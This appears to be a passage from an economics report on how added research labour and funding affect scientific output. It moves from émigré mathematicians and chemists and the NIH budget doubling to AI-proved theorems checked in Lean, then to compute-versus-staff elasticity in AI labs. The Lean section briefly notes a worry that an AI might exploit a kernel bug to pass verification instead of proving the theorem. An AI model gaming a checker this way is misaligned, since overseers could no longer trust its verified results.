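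Because journals have limited space, the number of papers might have stayed flat even if mathematics had advanced faster. Citations to the papers were slightly above the prediction, but again not by more than chance could explain, and they may also be limited because readers have limited time. Borjas and Doran compared the ten countries with the most mathematicians and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians competed more in international journals. They concluded that jobs and journal space had both been scarce.

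The predictions cover only mathematicians who had published before 1990, so they leave out the effect on the next generation. Students of Soviet advisers published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3 percent of students had such an adviser, and students whose American advisers worked in Soviet fields published less than before. Borjas and Doran's rough calculation puts the net effect on students at slightly negative.

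Soviet ideas also affected the size of research teams. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. This happened outside the United States too, so émigrés joining American teams cannot be the whole explanation. Agrawal and his co-authors think that as a field accumulates knowledge, each person can master a smaller part of it, so more problems require several specialists. The growth in teams makes the fall in American output more striking, because Borjas and Doran gave every co-author full credit for a paper, so larger teams should have raised the counts in the fields where they fell.

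### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

On April 7, 1933, the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university staff, who were "not of Aryan descent". Göttingen's famous mathematics department lost more than half of its scientists, while some departments lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombers destroyed many university buildings. They were attacking whole cities and could rarely choose which buildings they hit, so the damage to a department had little to do with the quality of its research.

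*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) used both events to compare how much people and facilities matter in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its buildings. (A standard deviation measures how much output typically varied.) The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing average ones.

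The lasting damage came from hiring, because departments that had lost good scientists recruited worse ones afterwards. Waldinger found in related research that the damage did not come from weaker work by the colleagues who stayed. A government can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but a scientist takes decades to train, and good scientists prefer to work near other good scientists.

These results help estimate the weights in the CES production function, which earlier cases left open. A small change in an input has a larger effect on output if that input has a larger weight. The short-run effect was four times as large for people as for buildings. With constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), that implies weights of roughly 80 percent for people and 20 percent for buildings. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.71, adding people without limit could multiply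 output by up to 56, compared with just under 6 with equal weights. In research where equipment has 80 percent of the weight, the ceiling would be 1.7.

A German university department of the 1930s is therefore a poor guide to research that depends on expensive machines. Even for such departments, the ceiling of 56 is very uncertain, because the value of σ is borrowed from manufacturing rather than estimated from these losses. Scientists whose offices had burned down could also share a neighbor's, so losing a tenth of the buildings may have reduced the useful space by much less than a tenth.

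### German chemists in America

The United States gained some of the scientists Germany lost. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) identified 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities in the early 1930s. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those eventually worked in the United States. Patents are a reasonable measure of progress in chemistry because chemical inventions are unusually easy to protect with them.

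The American patent office sorts inventions into technology classes. Thirteen of the émigrés had patents, in a total of 60 classes, and other German chemists had patents in another 106. Moser and colleagues compared how many patents American inventors received in the two groups of classes between 1920 and 1970. Any general growth of American chemistry in areas where Germany had been strong would have affected both groups. After 1933, patenting rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes, and it stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

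The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off anyway. To check this, Moser and her co-authors repeated the comparison using the fields in which any of the dismissed chemists had held American patents before 1933. Those chemists had chosen their fields before they knew they would have to leave. The estimate rose to 71 percent. They think the émigrés were instead pushed toward less promising work, partly by anti-Semitism among American employers. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

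The size of the effect is also uncertain, given the gap between 31 and 71 percent. The estimate fell most when Moser and colleagues allowed for existing trends in each class, so some of the growth may have begun before the émigrés came.

The émigrés received only 157 American patents. At the average number of patents per class, a 31 percent rise in 60 classes over nearly four decades amounts to tens of thousands of patents, which is a lot to attribute to 26 people. But younger German chemists who had not yet become professors also emigrated and worked in the same fields, and the estimate presumably includes their influence too.

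Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. The émigrés attracted other Americans to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes, while American inventors who already worked there did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active in these fields after 1940, and people who had worked with those co-inventors also patented much more in them after 1933. This pattern fits the idea that the émigrés passed on knowledge that Americans had lacked.

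The First World War tested the same idea in reverse. The war and the later boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies cut researchers on the two sides off from each other's recent work. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that basic science declined, as did its use in new technology. They compared scientists who had relied on the latest research from abroad with scientists who had relied on research from home, so a general wartime decline cannot explain the result.

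### Doubling the NIH budget

Extra money can pay for more scientists and equipment, but adding either takes time. The table gives approximate figures for the NIH's main type of research grant, along with the agency's total budget.

| Year | Budget ($ billion) | Applications | Grants awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | 27.1 | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
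| 2006 | 28.6 | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the budget grew by about two thirds in the five years to 2003. The number of new grants rose by only about 40 percent, partly because grants became larger. Applications rose just as fast, so the success rate hardly changed. Meanwhile, universities had built laboratories and hired researchers, expecting the money to keep growing. When the growth stopped, those researchers still needed grants, and by 2006 an applicant was less likely to win one than before the doubling began.

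Freeman and Van Reenen studied the episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) because Congress was considering something similar for physics and chemistry. They concluded that the quick rise and abrupt slowdown in spending had disrupted the job market for researchers, and that the extra money had not fixed the problems that keep many young people out of science. They recommended favoring younger scientists over equally able older ones, because a grant also trains its recipient and a younger scientist has more years to use the training.

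*Rescuing US Biomedical Research from Its Systemic Flaws* (2014), by Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus, who ran the NIH when the doubling began, blamed the way American laboratories are staffed. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates) do most of the work. Laboratory heads therefore train many more scientists than are needed to replace them, which works only if the whole system keeps expanding. The paper reported that the share of scientists with the NIH's standard grant who were under 36 fell from 18 percent in 1983 to about 3 percent in 2010. The decline began long before the doubling, so the doubling did not cause it, but the extra money did not reverse it either.

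The effect on research output is harder to establish because the doubling had no comparison group. In *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?* (2007), the biophysicist Frederick Sachs found that the number of American biomedical papers had kept growing at about its old pace despite the extra funding. But he was writing only four years after the doubling ended, and a new laboratory can easily take that long to produce its first important papers.

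Other researchers have compared scientists or research areas that received different amounts of money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), studied applicants who had scored just above or just below the line for an NIH grant. A typical grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7 percent. But many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, so the comparison does not measure the effect of having no funding at all. In a 2019 study, Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues compared research areas instead of individuals, which let them count discoveries that helped people other than the grant holder. They found that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to between two and three more patents by private companies. Extra money therefore does produce research, even if the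 publication record shows no sudden acceleration.

### How much of the money becomes research

When a government suddenly spends more on research, some of the extra money goes to paying the same scientists more. Austan Goolsbee explained why in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and a country cannot quickly train many more scientists, so laboratories compete for those who already exist. He compared federal research spending with the earnings of American scientists and engineers in census surveys, and found that pay rose significantly with spending, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended heavily on defense contracts.

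He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government money buys could be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, roughly a quarter to a third of additional spending buys no additional research. The loss could be larger, because private companies must also pay the higher salaries and so may employ fewer scientists.

Medical research differs from the fields where Goolsbee found the largest effects, because American laboratories could recruit large numbers of postdocs from abroad. The NIH's money therefore funded many more junior researchers without raising their pay much. Permanent jobs and later grants became scarce instead.

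These figures give a rough estimate of λ, the exponent that measures how much progress immediately speeds up when research effort rises. If the NIH's spending rose by two thirds and a quarter to a third of the increase went into higher pay, its research effort rose by 45 to 50 percent. The work it funded should then have sped up by the same amount if λ was 1, or by a little over 20 percent if λ was 0.5. Sachs saw no acceleration of either size in the number of papers, which suggests that λ was below 0.5 for the first few years.

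That estimate could easily be too low. The NIH pays for only part of American biomedical research, and the effort may have produced better papers rather than more of them. Universities also took several years to use the money. Still, the result fits Bloom and colleagues' expectation that a sudden expansion of research yields less at first than a gradual one.

### Room for newcomers

Neither the émigré chemists nor the émigré mathematicians made established researchers in their fields more productive, and established mathematicians in the Soviet fields became less productive. Total output rose only in chemistry, where newcomers could enter. According to National Research Council surveys, American industrial laboratories employed about 11,000 scientists and engineers in 1933 and about 28,000 in 1940. A chemist who learned a new technique from an émigré could find a company that wanted to use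 it, and the patent office did not limit the number of patents. The Soviet mathematicians also brought valuable knowledge, but they filled university jobs that other mathematicians would have held.

The NIH's extra money expanded American biomedicine mostly by paying for more of the research that laboratories were already doing. It did not introduce a body of unfamiliar results comparable to the one the émigrés brought.

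All of these changes were small by the standards of AI forecasts. The Soviet émigrés added about 1 percent to the number of American mathematicians and about 4 percent to their papers. In the most Soviet fields, the émigrés' share of papers was 12 percent, but even a 12 percent increase in research labor is far too small to reveal a ceiling. In the CES function with equal weights, such an increase raises output by about 5.8 percent whether σ is 0.71 or 1. The two values give clearly different results only for much larger increases, such as the 900-fold one that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume.

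## AI reasoning applied to mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the Soviet émigrés, AI mathematicians do not compete for university posts. A company can add one by running another copy of its model. The copy needs no laboratory, patients or growing season, so mathematics is the clearest case so far of cognitive labor growing with little need for other inputs to grow.

In July 2025 the best AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By December 2026 AI systems had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including the Riemann hypothesis.

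Mathematicians need reasoning, the existing literature, and a way to check their proofs. Models learn much of the literature in training, so one model can draw on combinations of fields that few people have mastered. That left checking as the likely bottleneck. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). If AI systems wrote proofs a hundred times faster but people still had to check each one by hand, most of the proofs would remain unchecked.

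### How Lean made checking cheap

Lean is a programming language for proofs. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones and a few standard axioms. Readers can therefore accept the proof without understanding it or trusting the person or machine that wrote it.

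For years, the hard part of checking a proof by computer was writing it as code. The German mathematician Peter Scholze had a proof so convoluted that he thought he might have missed something. As Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether someone could type it into the proof checker Lean. Volunteers needed about half a year to confirm the part that worried him, and another year to finish. AI models can now do this translation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had translated Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

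Lean cannot check whether the code states the theorem that people have in mind. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the written proof that came with it. The Lean proof can still be valid, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

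The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. He had not seen one do so unless somebody told it to. He still set out to build a safer checker, and on July 30 he explained his first design to Claude. That design was too slow. By November he had another, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This repair took less than four months, compared with the roughly fifty years the power loom took to catch up with the spinning mule.

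### Results from May to December 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum number grows barely faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026).

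In July a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network has no link whose removal would split it, one can choose loops in it so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The user had told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem, but it produced a proof after one hour, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

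On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if a transformation of space given by polynomials passes a simple test at every point, another polynomial transformation must undo it. A counterexample is easy to check, since one only has to confirm that it passes the test and sends two different points to the same place. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified Alpöge's counterexample by the next morning in London.

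On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had reported progress on the same problem hours earlier, building on a program two other mathematicians began.

Three results in October 2026 overturned assumptions about how long certain computations must take. Researchers had believed that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero requires about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places requires about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with a proof that originated with an Anthropic model. For a list of a million numbers,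 an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps, so the result is important for theory but has almost no practical effect.

The third result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the problem 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's refutation appeared on October 26 with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

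On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices can be done in about n^2.25 operations but no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, November 2026). The best earlier method took about n^2.37. On December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

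### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, a simple formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x × log x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

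In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But it had raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. The technique could not reach 100 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before.

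The successful route began with a result that OpenAI released on October 6. Alpöge recognized it as a weak form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 on an easier, related problem. The easier problem involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero m times over at each solution, as x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most d/m solutions. The repeats make the bound sharp. Mathematicians normally find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

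Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two ideas might be combined, and steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetrical function into another. It suggested using about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge had little mastery of some of the theory this required, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His timeline ends on November 16, 41 days after OpenAI's release, but he and Claude had already worked together for months, and he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student.

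On November 20 he published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. He didn't include a written version because the ones he had ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Mathematicians checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of release and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Two tools confirmed that the code proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on November 21.

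AI has also sped up the checking of ordinary written proofs. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres notes that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

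### Shortening the proof

According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of the 17 million lines of code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. The shortage of usable literature therefore still created a great deal of work for a machine-checked proof, but AI could do that work.

Volunteers immediately began shortening the proof. Automatically removing unused code cut at most 8 percent, and by November 26 they had removed about a fifth. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the whole proof with Claude. On November 25, five days after the original release, they released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of 76,000. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the new version in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented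 machine. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed every check on November 26.

After that the shortening stalled. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition by November 27, but they had removed only 1.5 percent of the statements on which the final theorem depends. Dehaye, who had once worked on the zeta function, thought that a much shorter proof would need a larger idea. Two days is a short time on which to base a claim of a plateau, though it was long compared with the pace of the preceding week.

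### The pace compared with earlier decades

One simple measure of pace is the Millennium Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 26 years. AI systems, and people working with them, then solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis within eleven weeks. Two solutions in one year is about 50 times the earlier rate.

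The figure of 50 is very imprecise because it rests on three events. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to about 3,000. Luck is still a poor explanation, because at the old rate the chance of two solutions in a given year would be about 1 in 1,400.

The measure leaves out most of what mathematicians do, such as inventing concepts, building theories and asking good questions. It also favors AI, because companies aim their models at famous problems for publicity. Famous problems are also a backlog, like the unexamined photographs in Galaxy Zoo, and took generations to accumulate. Four Millennium Problems remain, so a rate of two a year could continue only until 2028, whatever happens to mathematics as a whole.

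Counting all results would avoid such small numbers, but there is no agreed way to count them. Williams reports 706 significant results in OpenAI's October release, while Torres cites a Quanta article that gives 377.

Judging by their forecasts, informed people did not expect this pace from what they had seen up to the summer. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still did not expect one until 2035. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI help. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026.

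### Attempts, failures and cost

Much less is known about the failures. The best record is *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), which describes Claude's attempt in August. All 650 ideas in the first round failed. The 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) amount to roughly 23 million words, which would take a person more than six months to read at eight hours a day. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, they would cost about $1,600, around a week's pay for a mathematician.

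Some successes cost even less. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a ChatGPT Pro subscription, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt. By contrast, OpenAI spent millions on Navier–Stokes, according to an earlier report that Williams cites.

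These figures do not give a success rate, which would require knowing how many problems OpenAI tried in October and how many people with subscriptions like Price's got nowhere. The low cost of an attempt matters more in mathematics than in most fields, because checking a proof in Lean costs almost nothing and rejects wrong ones. A company can therefore generate 650 bad ideas with little loss if mathematicians don't have to review them. A drug company cannot screen out 650 bad compounds as easily, because its laboratory tests are poor predictors and the decisive test takes years.

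### More reasoning and better reasoning

AI companies added reasoning to mathematics by running more copies of their models for longer, which took more computing power, and by building better models at the same time. The distinction between more copies and better models matters for what forecasters can learn from mathematics, because the production functions used for the other cases treat all units of labor as identical.

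The cycle double cover proof suggests that the quality of the model's thinking mattered, not just the quantity. Even if the model thought 100 times as fast as a person and 100 copies worked together, in one hour they would have done 10,000 hours of thinking, or about five years of full-time work by one mathematician. People had surely spent longer than that on the conjecture in 50 years. The model's reasoning, or the range of methods it knew, must have suited the problem better than what most of them had brought to it.

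The Riemann hypothesis case is harder to interpret. Claude failed in August and succeeded by November, but OpenAI published a useful idea in between, and an expert, Alpöge, guided the November work. Anthropic's models may also have improved. Nobody has repeated the November work with the August model or without Alpöge, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Quality and quantity rose together, so the 50-fold acceleration does not show what 50 or 1,000 times as many mathematicians of the old kind would have achieved, and it cannot be used to calculate σ, the elasticity of substitution. The émigrés are better evidence on the first question, though there were few of them.

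Mathematics would gain a lot from scaling up reasoning even with a low σ, because reasoning has nearly all the weight. If everything else has a weight of 5 percent, the ceiling under the CES formula at σ = 0.71 is about 1,800 times the original output. With equal weights, it is just under 6 times. A field that depends heavily on experiments, as AI research does, could gain far less from the same models.

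### What is scarce now

Computing power is one constraint, at least for people outside the AI companies. Dehaye was using his own AI agents to work on a shorter version of the Riemann proof when Anthropic's edition overtook him. He thought he had found one more useful step, but could not carry it out in competition with others who had more resources.

Human understanding of the proof is further behind. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to it in conventional language. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements but proves none of them outright. Alpöge published before he had mastered much of the mathematics. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months looking for insights in the proof, and thinks it is too early to say whether its ideas will apply in other areas.

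This may slow people more than it slows AI. A model can use any theorem that Lean has accepted, whether or not a person understands the proof. But the Riemann proof depended on Alpöge noticing a connection between OpenAI's argument and Stepanov's, which he could do because he understood both. If OpenAI had released only millions of lines of code, he would probably have missed the connection, and it is unclear whether a model would have spotted it.

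Mathematicians also differ on how much it matters if people stop understanding proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao is enthusiastic and expects the field to feel altogether different soon. Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medalist, worries that mathematicians will lose the direct experience of understanding. In his view, proving theorems faster would not fully make up for that loss. On that view, the output of mathematics may have risen by less than the number of solved problems.

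People still choose most of the problems and decide exactly what they mean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Erdős left behind. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. This work matters because a careless version may be trivially true or false, and a model can then solve it without making progress on the question Erdős had in mind. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones.

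## AI research when computing power grew faster than research staff

AI research depends on experiments far more than mathematics does. Since 2012, AI developers' compute has grown far faster than their research staff. Forecasters expect the opposite imbalance, with abundant researchers and scarce compute, but the record is still evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution, as it was in the Soviet case.

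### How fast each input grew

Most of the growth rates below come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The rate for OpenAI comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

| | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a notable model | 4- to 5-fold | since 2010 |
| All compute available to OpenAI | about 4-fold | 2023–2025 |
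| World capacity of AI chips | about 3.3-fold | recent years |
| Staff at leading developers | 2- to 3-fold | 2023–2025 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold | 2012–2023 |

At these rates, training compute grew by a factor of 4 million to 50 million from 2012 to 2023. Research staff cannot have kept up, although no staffing data for today's leading developers goes back that far, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 2012. Three people built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current boom in 2012. A team of three that grew as fast as training compute would have had at least 12 million people by 2023. The leading developers employ thousands, so compute per researcher probably grew by a factor of thousands.

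The gap between compute growth and staff growth has been much smaller in recent years. According to The Information, OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees during 2023 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Staff growth of two to three times a year comes to 4- to 9-fold over two years, so compute per employee rose only two to four times, about as much as capital per hour worked rose in Britain over 113 years.

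Even these figures only roughly measure research inputs. Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that many OpenAI employees do support work that Google's count of AI staff may leave out. Developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, so its research compute grew more slowly than the total. Most research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

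Algorithmic efficiency rose at a fairly steady pace throughout, about 3-fold a year, though some estimates that cover every stage of building a model go as high as tenfold. Thousands of times more compute per researcher therefore sustained algorithmic progress but did not accelerate it, much as a growing research effort did for computer chips. Overall AI progress was much faster than algorithmic progress because better algorithms multiply the effect of larger training runs. Training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, so the combined gain was more than 13-fold a year.

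### How much of the progress came from larger scale

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a language model in 2023 needed about 1/22,000 of the compute needed in 2012 to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

The researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as a typical design from before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments did not cover, such as better training data, brought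 the total gain to about 76-fold. That left a gain of nearly 300-fold unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gap could come from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The largest such change was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to the Transformer of 2017, which processes a whole passage at once. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated that it was 77 times as efficient for the training runs of 2017.

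The other change was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute in larger training runs.

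At 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 to everything else they included. Together these multiply to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total.

After 2017, efficiency relative to an LSTM could keep rising without any new discovery, because companies trained larger Transformers. In one of the paper's examples, a series of ever larger models of the same modern design becomes 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to ordinary Transformers. For tiny training runs, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

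The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than the factor of 352. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged gains of this kind negligible, but it fitted formulas to published results in which compute and the quality of algorithms rose together. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and they had to extrapolate to training runs up to a million times larger. When they changed the difference in scaling by 25 percent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gains they could account for. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models trained to reason at length, which have since become important.

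If algorithms need growing training runs to deliver their gains, a million AI researchers on fixed hardware would achieve less than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, after which it stays at T². But today's hardware, even if fixed, would be enormous by 2017 standards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when progress depends on scale, a larger fixed compute budget may allow a larger improvement. A discovery as important as the Transformer could therefore bring a large one-time gain.

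### Two estimates of σ from the same companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. Under a CES function, that implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, companies use ten times as much compute per employee, and the division of spending stays the same. If σ is 2, they use a hundred times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0, they change nothing, and compute's share falls.

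The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu regressed compute per employee on relative prices, with a separate constant for each company. The slope, which estimates σ, was 2.58, making compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then considered that research may depend on the number of experiments researchers can run rather than the amount of compute they have. A near-frontier experiment is close in size to the largest training runs of its time, so it needs more compute every year. The number a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but this does not affect σ as long as the factor stays constant. Adding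 a term for training compute to the equation lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not help without more experiments.

Both results come from the growing share of spending that went to compute. Compute became cheaper, and if buyers spend a larger share of their budget on an input whose price is falling, they must be substituting it for something else. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If experiments are treated as the input, buyers spent a larger share on something whose price was rising, presumably because they could not do without it.

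Forecasts depend heavily on which of these estimates is used. With equal weights and everything else fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 would make progress 35 times faster if σ is 2.58 and no faster if σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu also show that if σ is below 1, AI that improves its own algorithms on fixed hardware cannot keep accelerating unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve.

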